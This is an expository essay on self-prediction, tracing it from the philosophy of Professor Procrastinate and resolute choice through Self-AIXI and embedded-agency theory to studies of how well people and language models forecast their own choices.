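Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed the case of Professor Procrastinate in 1986. He is the best person to review a book but tends to put things off. Suppose that accepting the invitation and writing the review is worth 10, accepting and never writing it is worth 0, and declining is worth 5 because someone less qualified will write it. His chance of writing the review after accepting is 0.2, so accepting is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average.

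Actualists believe Procrastinate should decline, because what he should do now depends on what he would actually do later. Possibilists believe he should accept, because it depends on the best course he *could* follow. The sophisticated planner, which forecasts its later choices correctly, reasons as an actualist does. White notes that the original debate is mostly about what is objectively right, whatever the agent knows. When probabilities are introduced, the dispute is about what Procrastinate should do given his evidence about himself.

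The actualist can argue that if ten professors like Procrastinate accepted, they would write two reviews between them on average, for a total value of 20, but if all ten declined, the total would be 50. An editor who knew that a colleague had only a 20% chance of finishing wouldn't send that colleague the book. Procrastinate seems to have no good reason to ignore the same evidence just because it is about him.

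The possibilist can reply that nothing prevents Procrastinate from writing the review. He would fail only because he chose not to write it, and people shouldn't be able to escape their duties by having bad habits. White quotes a comparison by the philosopher David Enoch, in which someone who ought to save a drowning child answers "but I'm not gonna", which is no excuse. The actualist also has to make an awkward claim, that Procrastinate shouldn't accept even though accepting and writing is the best thing he can do.

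White replies that cases like Enoch's concern what someone is willing to do at the time. They show that a person's present unwillingness can't cancel what they should do now, but not that they should ignore how they are likely to behave next month. Procrastinate can't make sure today that he will write the review, so he has good reason to decline. This doesn't excuse him from writing it if he accepts.

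### Self-management and excuses

White also considers someone who would like to phone their mother on Mother's Day but has good reason to expect they will say something cruel. An email would be less kind than a pleasant call but better than a cruel one. The philosopher Berislav Marušić argues that people who predict their own free acts evade responsibility, because they look for evidence about something they should decide. White answers that the caller can't settle in advance how they will speak during the call. They can admit this and still accept that they would be to blame for what they said.

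The reasons for trying also matter even when an agent predicts failure. If Procrastinate's review were worth 30, accepting would be worth 6 on average, and he should accept even though he would probably never write it.

But White doesn't think expected value settles every case. Pierre knows a friend's secret and is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to reveal it eventually, so he reveals it now, when it will make him popular. If he is almost certain to betray his friend anyway, expected value may favour getting something in return. White objects that Pierre is taking advantage of his own failing. The person who sends the email wants to spare their mother's feelings, which is also a reason to phone her and be kind, whereas Pierre acts for a benefit that a loyal friend would give up.

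White's anti-opportunism constraint rules out Pierre's reasoning. When someone expects to fail at the best option, a reason can justify the second-best only if it doesn't also favour the second-best over the best. White gives no numerical rule, but Procrastinate's choice shows how the constraint could work. Suppose declining has a value of 5, with 4 from the other person's review and 1 from a holiday he would have to cancel if he accepted. The holiday favours declining even over writing the review himself, so it doesn't count. The remaining 4 is more than the 2 he expects from accepting, so he may decline. If the other person's review were worth 1 and the holiday 4, only the 1 would count, and he should accept even though declining has the higher total value.

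An agent that follows this constraint may knowingly choose the worse result. White concedes that it would be better overall for Pierre to gain something from the betrayal than to betray his friend for nothing. The constraint makes no difference to an agent that values only one thing, such as total happiness, because its reasons can't conflict in the required way, though White thinks it implausible that all reasons come from a single value.

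The constraint doesn't cover every dubious use of self-prediction. In another of White's examples, Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full pack to save $10 if she relapses. Saving money doesn't conflict with quitting, so the constraint allows it, but keeping the cigarettes makes a relapse more likely. White considers giving special weight to acts that help people carry out their intentions, but isn't sure this is necessary. Comparing expected values may be enough. If Patty has an 80% chance of relapsing, throwing the pack away costs her $8 on average. If quitting is worth $10,000 to her, she should throw it away as long as this raises her chance of success by more than 0.08 percentage points.

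### Whether a plan can make the forecast true

Procrastinate could also try to raise his chance of writing the review, and he should accept if he can get it above 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes several methods of this kind, such as promising a friend or joining a savings scheme that penalizes withdrawals. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. These methods either change what the later self stands to gain or take the choice away.

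Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that adopting a plan can sometimes make it rational for an agent to follow the plan even when the agent now prefers something else. Philosophers call this view resolute choice. Bratman thinks rational agents have a general reason to stick to their plans and should consider whether they would later regret a change. Gauthier and McClennen evaluate a whole way of deliberating by how well it serves the agent, instead of evaluating each act separately.

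Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this view. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. If they qualify, they will get the money before it is time to drink and can keep it even if they don't, so by then they will have nothing to gain from drinking. If they foresee this and are confident that they won't drink, it seems they can't form the intention, so they don't get the money.

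Gauthier and McClennen hold that someone who did well to adopt the plan should drink the toxin. A person who reliably reasons this way can predict that they will drink it, so they can sincerely intend to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers find this view completely counterintuitive. Philosophers agree more about Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who gets $10,000 each time he permanently turns up an electric current by an amount too small to feel. If he accepts every increase up to the thousandth, he ends up in agony, so he does better to choose a stopping point and keep to it.

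An agent may fail to keep to a plan even if keeping to it is rational. Procrastinate needs evidence of what he does after making plans, and he has to know where the figure of 0.2 comes from. If it comes from reviews he accepted without planning when to write them, a plan might improve his chances. But if he sincerely planned every one of those reviews and finished one in five, the figure already includes the effect of planning, so making another plan of the same kind gives him no reason to raise it.

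Confidence may help him if his behaviour responds to it. Suppose his chance of writing is 0.8 if he is confident that he will and 0.2 if he isn't. Either forecast can then be accurate, and if he can make himself confident, accepting is worth 8. But if confidence raises his chance only to 0.3, he will accept because he expects 8 and get 3 on average, which is worse than declining.

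## Learning to predict oneself and detecting the errors

Professor Procrastinate can base his forecast on his own record. Suppose he doesn't know whether he is a diligent reviewer, who finishes 80% of the reviews he accepts, or a lax one, who finishes 20%, and considers both equally likely. His forecast is 50%, so accepting a review is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as declining. He accepts one and doesn't finish it. A lax reviewer is four times as likely as a diligent one to leave a review unfinished, so he now puts the chance that he is lax at 80%. His forecast falls to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Accepting is now worth 3.2, so he declines every later invitation.

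If he is lax, he has used his record to correct his self-model. But if he is diligent and had a bad month, accepting is really worth 8, and he will never find out, because he can't learn whether he would finish reviews by declining them. Researchers have proved that some idealised agents learn to predict what they actually do. These agents can still be wrong about actions they never try.

### AIXI and Self-AIXI

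AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, gives every computable environment a weight. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept (an observation and a reward). It then multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave the percept, and rescales the weights. AIXI plans using the weighted average of the environments' predictions, a mixture written ξ, and assumes that it will always choose the best action later.

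ξ covers the world but not the agent. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define an agent called Self-AIXI that adds a second mixture, ζ, over its own possible policies:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(p | h) p(a | h).

Here h is the history so far, and the sum runs over a class P of candidate policies. For each candidate p, p(a | h) is the probability that it takes action a, and ω(p | h) is its current weight. When the agent takes action a, it multiplies the weight of p by p(a | h)/ζ(a | h), so candidates that predicted the action gain weight. Self-AIXI's own policy π is

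π(h) = the action a with the highest Q(h, a),

where Q(h, a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes a now and afterwards acts as ζ predicts, in the world that ξ predicts. The mixture ζ is therefore the agent's π̂. A chess program that planned like AIXI would sacrifice its rook, but one that planned like Self-AIXI and had learned its own error rate would take the draw.

Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead, but it can still learn to act well. The action it chooses is always at least as good, by its own estimate, as what ζ predicted. That action then enters the history, so ζ learns to predict the improvement, and the next estimate is based on a better policy.

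#### What the convergence proof needs

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected value of Self-AIXI's policy approaches that of AIXI's, on the histories that Self-AIXI itself produces. The proof has three main steps:

1. If the agent's real policy is in P with a positive weight, the predictions of ζ converge to what the agent does.
2. The most that the agent can gain by choosing the best action now, instead of following ζ, is the total variation distance between the futures that π and ζ produce. This gain therefore shrinks to zero.
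3. If no single change of action gains more than β on average, the policy's value is less than β/(1 − γ(1 + α)) below the best possible, where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose the agent's real policy is deterministic and starts with a weight of 1/1,024. Whenever the agent takes an action to which ζ gave a probability of ½ or less, the weight of the real policy at least doubles. The weight never falls, and it can double only ten times before it reaches 1. The agent can therefore take such actions at most ten times, however long it runs.

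The third step depends on α, which limits how much further from optimal the policy can be after a badly chosen action than after the actions the agent actually takes. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 if α = 0 and 1 if α = 0.1. Since values lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 1 rules nothing out. Catt and colleagues call a policy "sensible off-policy" if α is small enough for the argument to work. They conjecture that Self-AIXI's policy meets this condition but don't prove it.

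In tests with computable approximations of both agents, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two. These results support learning a self-model as a practical method, but they don't show that the condition on α holds.

### A class that includes the learner

The convergence result requires a grain of truth, meaning that P must give the agent's real policy positive weight. Catt and colleagues assume this and leave the search for a suitable class to later work.

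The search is difficult because the agent's policy depends on ζ, which depends on P. Suppose P contains 50 programs that each choose an action within 1,000 steps. An agent that runs them all to calculate ζ may need 50,000 steps, and there may be no 1,000-step program that makes the same choices. We could add the agent's policy to P, but this would change ζ. The agent might then choose differently, in which case the policy we added would no longer be its own.

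*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* solves this problem with a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The class P contains every policy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. Such a program can calculate each action's value to any finite precision, but that isn't enough to recognize when two values are exactly equal. The oracle breaks such ties, at random if necessary. A program with the oracle can therefore make all of Self-AIXI's choices, so Self-AIXI's policy belongs to P.

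The proof lets the agent use one oracle to model both itself and its environment. This is easier to justify than assuming that separate players share an oracle, since all the predictions belong to one agent. The real world doesn't have to contain an oracle, as long as it is one of the environments the agent considers.

This construction shows that an agent can consistently hold beliefs that include the truth about its own policy, but not that a machine with limited memory and time could do so. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* notes that nobody has established the "sensible off-policy" condition for any combination of policies and environments.

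### Predicting the agent and the world together

Self-AIXI learns about itself only from its actions and about the world only from its percepts. Meulemans and colleagues instead use a single mixture over "universes", each of which predicts both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent's own actions can then be evidence about the world, including about other agents that may reason similarly.

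Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with Critch's payoffs: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and otherwise 3 for the defector and 0 for the other. The agent believes that the other player runs similar code and has a 0.8 probability of making the same choice. If it cooperates, it expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it defects, it expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so it cooperates. If it believed that the other player would cooperate with probability 0.5 regardless of what the agent chose, it would expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it would defect.

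This agent follows a form of evidential decision theory. One version plans one step ahead and uses its self-model for everything after that, as Self-AIXI does. Another plans k steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues explain that once the self-model has learned to predict k-step planning, planning another k steps on top of it works like planning 2k steps, and so on.

They prove that if the true universe has a positive weight in the mixture, the agent's predictions of its later actions and percepts converge to the truth with probability 1. They also construct mixtures that meet this condition, using either reflective oracles or a similar device of their own. Since the true universe includes the agent, what the agent has to learn depends partly on its initial beliefs, because different starting weights could make it act differently.

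The guarantee applies to histories that the true universe produces, and therefore to the path the agent actually takes. Meulemans and colleagues require the mixture to give every possible history positive probability, to avoid dividing by zero when the agent considers an action it would never take. The agent therefore has a forecast for such an action, but the forecast may be wrong.

### Learning without a grain of truth

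Researchers often assert that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, but Wyeth and Hutter found no solid formal proof. They therefore studied Joint AIXI, a version that uses one mixture for both its actions and percepts but has no oracle. Its way of choosing actions is harder to compute than the processes in its mixture, so the mixture may not include a true model of the agent's own behavior.

Wyeth and Hutter's negative result concerns a very simple world that returns each action as the next percept, so an agent that outputs 1 then sees 1. They prove that for some sequences of actions, Joint AIXI's mixture never becomes reliably confident of the next percept. In this mixture, a hypothesis that predicts every percept can still lose weight because it predicts the actions badly. Ordinary AIXI does learn this world, because only percepts affect its weights.

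The positive result depends on rescaling the mixture's probabilities to add up to 1. They can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs behind the mixture stop producing output. For example, the mixture might give the next percept a probability of 0.3 of being 1 and 0.1 of being 0, with the remaining 0.6 on there being no next percept. Rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25. The rescaled probability of the correct percept converges to 1 in any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

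The negative result is a worst case. The harmful sequences are uncomputable, and the proof treats them as if an adversary had chosen them. Nobody knows whether Joint AIXI's own choices would ever form such a sequence. So the theorem shows that the usual guarantee is missing, but not that the agent would fail in practice.

### Actions the agent never takes

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) describes an agent on one island that wants to reach another. The agent swims well, and once in the water it would swim, because that would then be its best action. But it isn't certain of this before it jumps. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent's self-model gives a 40% chance that it will swim and a 60% chance that it will sink, jumping looks worth 0.4, so it stays.

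The agent's self-model contains two candidate policies, "stay, but swim if in the water" and "stay, but sink if in the water". Both correctly predict that the agent will stay, so their weights remain at 40% and 60%. From then on, the agent predicts its own behaviour perfectly, yet it gets half of what it could have got. This doesn't contradict the theorems on prediction, because the agent's only error concerns an action it never takes.

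A self-model can have the same problem even when it is nearly certain of the right policy. Suppose the agent gives 99% to its real policy, "stay, but swim if in the water", 0.9% to jumping and then sinking, and 0.1% to jumping and then swimming. To value jumping, it asks what it would expect if it learned that it had jumped. Learning that would rule out the real policy, which never jumps. Nine-tenths of the remaining probability is on sinking, so jumping looks worth 0.1. The agent that believed it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits made a similar mistake.

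If the agent kept its original weights when it considered jumping, it would expect to swim with probability 0.991, so it would jump. One formula in Catt and colleagues' paper does keep the original weights, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* argues that this was probably unintended, because it conflicts with the rest of the paper. Keeping the weights wouldn't help the agent whose original forecast was 40%.

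Wyeth argues that the "sensible off-policy" condition comes close to assuming what it is meant to help prove. In this example, it amounts to knowing that the agent would swim even though it has never jumped in. He tried to replace the condition with a clearer one, that the agent starts out confident enough that it will keep choosing actions by the same rule. He later marked his proof as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

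AIXI would jump at once, because it assumes that it will choose the best action later. The same assumption can be dangerous. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. A robot that planned like AIXI would keep going back to those rooms, each time expecting to behave properly. An agent with a learned self-model could notice that it tends to misbehave there. Wyeth suspects an inherent trade-off between trusting one's later choices and being able to learn that they may go wrong.

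An agent could also jump in as an experiment. This would correct the swimmer's forecast, whereas retraining the self-model on what the agent already does would not. But an agent that would in fact sink would not survive the experiment. Catt and colleagues cite a result that agents with some stronger guarantees of eventually acting optimally are also certain to die.

### Whether an agent's record can reveal a costly merger

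An agent may also want to know whether its self-model is too coarse. In the preprint *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, Huang (2026) studies when an agent can tell from its own record that merging states leads to a loss. Merging a group of states is harmless if the same action is best in every state in the group that can occur. Otherwise, the agent has to accept a loss in some of them.

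Suppose the delivery robot's self-model treats "full battery" and "nearly flat battery" as the same state. The robot should set out if its battery is full and recharge if it is nearly flat, and either mistake results in a loss of 1. If the battery is nearly flat 20% of the time, the robot does best by always setting out, with an average loss of 0.2 per decision. The average loss from merging the states is greatest, at 0.5, when they are equally common.

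Now suppose the robot might instead be in a town with chargers along every route, where setting out is always right. Its record lists its commands and the merged battery state, but not whether its parcels arrived. The same record is then equally likely in both towns. If the robot initially considers the two towns equally likely, no analysis of the record can identify its town more reliably than a coin toss, however long the record is.

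More generally, let D be the total variation distance between the distributions of records the agent would expect if the merger were harmful and if it were harmless. If the agent considers both cases equally likely, the best possible test is wrong with probability (1 − D)/2. With D = 0.6, it is wrong 20% of the time. For the machine that had to delete a skill, D was 0, because its record was the same whichever skill had three tasks.

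#### Ways out

Huang describes three situations in which the agent can avoid this problem. In one, it already knows how its world works, so it can calculate what it loses by merging states without consulting its record. In another, it merges no states, though a bounded agent rarely has the resources to keep them all separate.

In the remaining case, the record includes the agent's losses, which helps only if the agent can also estimate the losses from other actions. A robot that always sets out without recharging might see 20% of its deliveries fail, but the reason could be a flat battery or customers who weren't at home. It may not be able to tell which unless it sometimes recharges first or has another way to compare recharging with setting out immediately. These three cases aren't the only ones possible, since any clue that makes the two kinds of record differ increases D.

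An agent can also pay for an outside check. If a wrong answer costs r per decision over the next T decisions, a perfect check is worth up to

(Tr/2)(1 − D).

For the robot, with r = 0.2, T = 100 and D = 0, the formula gives 10. With D = 0.6 it gives only 4, because the record already provides a fairly good answer. The formula assumes that the agent knows a good alternative policy to switch to, and that mistakes in either direction are equally bad.

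An agent that can gather evidence by acting can make its chance of error, δ, as small as it likes. Huang shows that the expected loss from testing grows roughly in proportion to log(1/δ), so reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% about doubles the loss. This result requires a finite list of known candidate worlds that the agent can tell apart by acting. It also assumes that the agent can keep its full test record, even though it normally acts on merged states. An agent that had to compress this record too might lose the evidence it needs.

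Huang acknowledges that the mathematics comes mostly from standard statistical testing. This makes the impossibility result easy to trust, but the result doesn't establish how often real agents have such uninformative records.

### Becoming easier to predict

An agent can also reduce its prediction errors by changing its behaviour. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to classify images or text while also predicting the activations of some of their own internal units. They multiplied the mean squared error of these predictions by a weight and added it to the classification loss.

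Training could reduce this error by improving the predictions or by making the activations simpler. A unit that always has the same activation is trivial to predict. To see whether the networks became simpler, Premakumar and colleagues removed the self-prediction outputs after training and compared what remained with ordinary networks of the same structure. They measured the spread of the connection strengths in the last layer and the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses.

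Both measures were lower in the self-predicting networks for handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews. Giving self-prediction more weight generally increased the effect. On the digits, the ordinary networks had no second task, so that comparison can't separate the effect of self-prediction from the effect of having an extra task.

The networks predicted their current activations, not their later choices, so the experiment doesn't test whether self-prediction improves planning. But it suggests that training can bring π closer to π̂, as well as the reverse. A planner trained this way might predict itself better because it had become simpler, and whether that helped would depend on how complex its task required it to be.

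Self-prediction didn't improve accuracy in recognising digits, and usually reduced it only slightly. But when Premakumar and colleagues gave self-prediction a high weight in their two smallest networks, with 64 and 128 hidden units, the networks often failed to learn the task at all.

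## Self-prediction measured in people and language models

Researchers can measure self-prediction by asking an agent what it will do, or by giving it a decision it can get right only by forecasting its later choices. A failure on either test is hard to interpret, because the agent may have a poor self-model, it may reason badly from a good one, or making the forecast may have changed its behaviour. Studies of people have found errors in both directions.

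### Investing with a way out

Chakraborty and Kendall (2022), in *Noisy Foresight*, designed a task in which people had to predict only their own behavior. Each participant starts with one dollar and decides how much to withdraw immediately, at a known return. The rest stays in a risky investment. The participant then learns whether the investment's return is high or low, and either accepts that return or takes a fallback. Participants know all the returns and probabilities from the start.

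In one version, participants get 1.5 times any money they withdraw immediately. The investment returns 2.2 times the money or nothing, with equal probability, and the fallback returns exactly what was invested. Anyone who prefers more money will accept the 2.2 and use the fallback otherwise, so the investment is worth an average of 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.6 times the amount invested. They would never take the low return, so it shouldn't matter whether it is 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1.

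The size of the low return matters to someone who expects to make mistakes. Suppose a person cares only about the average payoff and thinks they will pick the worse return 10% of the time. If the low return is 0, they value the investment at 1.49 and withdraw everything. If it is 1, they value the investment at 1.54 and leave the money in.

Chakraborty and Kendall recruited 249 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Each person made 20 of these decisions, one for each combination of five sets of terms and four values of the low return. The participants then chose how much to put into five lotteries that paid what the investment would pay someone who always chose correctly. These choices measured their attitude to risk. Another 251 people did a longer version with an extra chance to withdraw in the middle.

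In the shorter task, people invested less on average whenever the low return was below the fallback, and about 60% of them showed this pattern individually. Inattention doesn't seem to explain it, because the pattern was stronger among the 44% who passed a basic check by putting everything into a lottery that could never pay less than withdrawing. Close to 90% of this group showed it. In three of the five sets of terms, the group invested an average of 75 cents when the low return was 1 and 49 cents when it was 0.

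Participants' later choices were much better than these investments suggest. Chakraborty and Kendall excluded 35 people who took the smaller return more than twice, so each of the remaining 214 made at most two such mistakes. This also removed the people with the best reason to expect mistakes. Practice made little difference, as only about 3% of participants invested significantly more over time.

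*High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2026) also found limited foresight among contestants playing for high stakes, but the contestants' choices improved over the period studied. They had to predict their rivals' choices as well as their own, and later contestants may have learned from earlier ones.

### The noisy self

Chakraborty and Kendall fitted six models to each person's decisions. The best overall was the "noisy self", in which a person expects to choose the better of two returns with probability

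1/(1 + e^(−νΔ)).

Here Δ is the difference in utility between the returns, and ν is how strongly the person expects to respond to it. If the returns are equal, the probability is 50%. If a certain difference makes it 75%, doubling that difference makes it 90%. The model describes only what people expect of themselves, so it allows for people expecting errors they never make.

The table gives the share of people for whom the noisy self fitted significantly better than each rival:

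| Rival model | What the person expects of the later choice | Shorter task | Longer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Always takes the better return | 55% | 52% |
| No fallback | Never uses the fallback | 22% | 39% |
| Cursed | Ignores how the choice will depend on the return drawn | 46% | 39% |
| Tremble | Errs with the same probability every time | 38% | 42% |
| Generalized mean | Gets some average of the two returns | 37% | 35% |

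In the shorter task, the "no fallback" model fitted significantly better than the "noisy self" model for 23% of people, and the reverse was true for about as many. But the "noisy self" model fitted the data better overall, and it failed to explain 7.5% of people, compared with 48% for the "no fallback" model.

Chakraborty and Kendall's model generally fit better when it also allowed people to give less weight to payoffs from later steps. They call this cognitive discounting, because all the money arrived at the same time and impatience couldn't explain it. With this addition, they estimate that people expected to make the right final choice 75% of the time in the shorter task and 70% in the longer one. The 75% figure probably understates people's confidence, because in a quarter of the problems the low return equalled the fallback, and the model treats a choice between equal returns as a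 coin toss.

In the longer task, people were partly right to expect mistakes. At the middle step they chose the worse action in 21% to 26% of decisions, depending on the return they were offered.

All these expectations are inferred from investments, so they may differ from what people would have said if asked. Someone might know that they would never choose 0 over 1 and still not use this knowledge when investing. Kendall suggests something similar in the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions*, which also reports that the study was published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*. He thinks people reason forward in time and don't ask how tomorrow's choice should affect today's. Caution about an uncertain return could also produce the same investments as the tremble model. The experiment therefore shows that people plan as if their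 later selves will err, but not that they believe they will.

### Gym visits and unfinished theses

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, found the opposite error in the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average and paid over $17 per visit. They could have paid $10 per visit with a ten-visit pass, saving about $600 each over their membership.

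Members predicted an average of 9.5 visits a month but made 4.17. At the predicted rate, an $80 monthly fee would have been about $8.40 per visit, so the contract would have been a good choice.

The choice of contract alone doesn't prove overconfidence. Some members may dislike paying for each visit, or may have given in to a salesperson. Others may want further visits to be free so that they go more often, as a sophisticated planner might. But none of these reasons explains why members predicted too many visits. DellaVigna and Malmendier think that people overestimate either their future self-control or how efficiently they will manage tasks that take effort.

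Members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract. Those on monthly contracts were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those on annual contracts, even though they paid extra for the right to leave at any time. Overconfidence could also explain these findings, but so could forgetting to cancel.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honours theses. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their predicted date. Even when asked to assume everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 48.6 days, and just under half finished by their worst-case date.

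Students who expected to take longer still generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. The pessimistic forecasts were less biased on average than the students' best estimates, but individual forecasts were no more accurate. They missed by an average of 23.2 days, compared with 22.6 for the best estimates, because more students overestimated their times.

In later studies, Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud as they made predictions. People mostly described how they would do the task and said little about past tasks. They also tended to blame past delays on temporary outside causes. When told to connect their past experience with the new prediction, they were no longer too optimistic. Observers, by contrast, overestimated how long someone else would take.

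*Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, reports that researchers have found it in personal, academic and work-related tasks. The size of the error is harder to establish, because asking for a forecast may change how people behave. A student who has named a date may work harder to meet it, so the thesis study may understate how late students usually are.

### Why people underrate some choices and overrate others

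Going to the gym takes effort now and brings most of its benefits later, so a naive planner with present bias will expect to go more often than they do. This doesn't apply to the investment task, where all the money arrives at once and the later choice takes no effort because people only have to pick the larger number.

People may also leave out different things when they imagine the future, depending on the task. Someone predicting when they will finish a thesis may treat their plan as a forecast, without allowing for illness, other work or loss of interest, which makes the forecast too optimistic. In the investment task, people seem not to plan the second step at all, so they leave out their own correct choice and their forecast is too pessimistic.

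Imprecise thinking could produce both errors even without a difference in motives. In *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, Oprea and Woodford (2026) review evidence that the brain handles imprecise information in a broadly Bayesian way, which can create systematic biases. Someone with only a vague idea of their later behaviour might rely partly on a general expectation, which would pull their forecast towards the middle. They would then underestimate the chance of doing something they almost always do and overestimate the chance of doing something they rarely do.

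If forecasts lay halfway between the truth and a coin toss, a person who always makes the right investment choice would expect to be right 75% of the time, and a gym member who goes 4.17 times in 30 days would predict about 9.6 visits. Both results are close to the reported figures, but this may be a coincidence. There is no reason to treat each day's gym visit as a coin toss, and the calculation doesn't explain why students finish their theses late.

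Both groups had evidence that could have corrected their forecasts. The investors repeatedly saw themselves choose correctly, and students in a classroom survey said they had finished about two-thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. Instructing people to connect past experience with their forecast improved predictions of completion times, but Chakraborty and Kendall didn't test a similar instruction. None of these studies gave both kinds of task to the same people, so they can't show whether one person makes both errors.

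### Language models predicting their own answers

Researchers can ask a language model to forecast its answer in one conversation and ask the real question in another, so the model can't change its answer to match the forecast. But models usually generate text partly at random, so even a perfect self-model can't always predict which answer the model will give.

Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. A forecaster that always predicts "yes" is right 70% of the time. If the model forecasts its answer by answering the question once in advance, the two answers match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. An outside forecaster that knows how often the model gives each answer can therefore predict the model better than the model can by answering once in advance.

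#### Binder's test

Much of the recent work builds on a 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues. They fine-tuned (further trained) models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained other models to predict the same properties of the first models' answers. As *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains, a model counts as introspective on this test if it predicts itself better than an equally informed outside model does, and Binder and colleagues' models met this criterion.

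They took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own workings that an observer can't get from its behaviour alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses another explanation, which is that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. The researchers who proposed this found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves after accounting for similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but finds no proof that they do so by examining their own processing.

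#### Tests of privileged access

Some tests compare a model's reports about itself with something researchers can measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Song and colleagues that asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether four models could judge the temperature used to generate sentences, both their own and other models'. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. All the temperatures tested were at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models were no better at predicting their own temperature than that of other models. This is weak evidence about forecasting in general,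 because temperature is applied after the network has calculated its probabilities. A model with good access to its own calculations could therefore still have to infer the temperature from the text.

Another experiment provides evidence of self-knowledge. Researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different attributes, then asked them in a separate conversation how much weight they gave each attribute. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 between the models' answers and the weights behind their choices. For models without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people prefer doesn't explain the result.

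The reports were still far from exact, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Fine-tuning may also have taught the models facts about their preferences, which they could repeat without observing how they make a decision. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also tests models on their own arbitrary preferences, to separate self-modelling from general skill at predicting text.

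*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations of its behaviour help other models predict what it will do. These explanations helped more than those from models in other families, even stronger ones. Some of the advantage may come from a model's access to its written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also had an advantage. Since the competing explanations came from different model families, the advantage could also come from greater similarity between the explaining model and the one being predicted.

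#### Learning from the record

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats Binder's comparison with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each was trained on data about its own behaviour and, separately, on data about the other's. The models then judged whether new claims about a model's behaviour were true. Training substantially improved their self-predictions, including on prompts from a source not used in training. But each model, when trained on the other's behaviour, predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the study found no evidence of privileged access.

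This result is more encouraging for planning than it may seem, because a planner needs an accurate forecast of its own behaviour, whether or not another model could make the same forecast. But the models judged individual yes-or-no claims, which is much easier than predicting a long sequence of choices. A model could do well on this test and still misjudge its chance of finishing a task with many steps.
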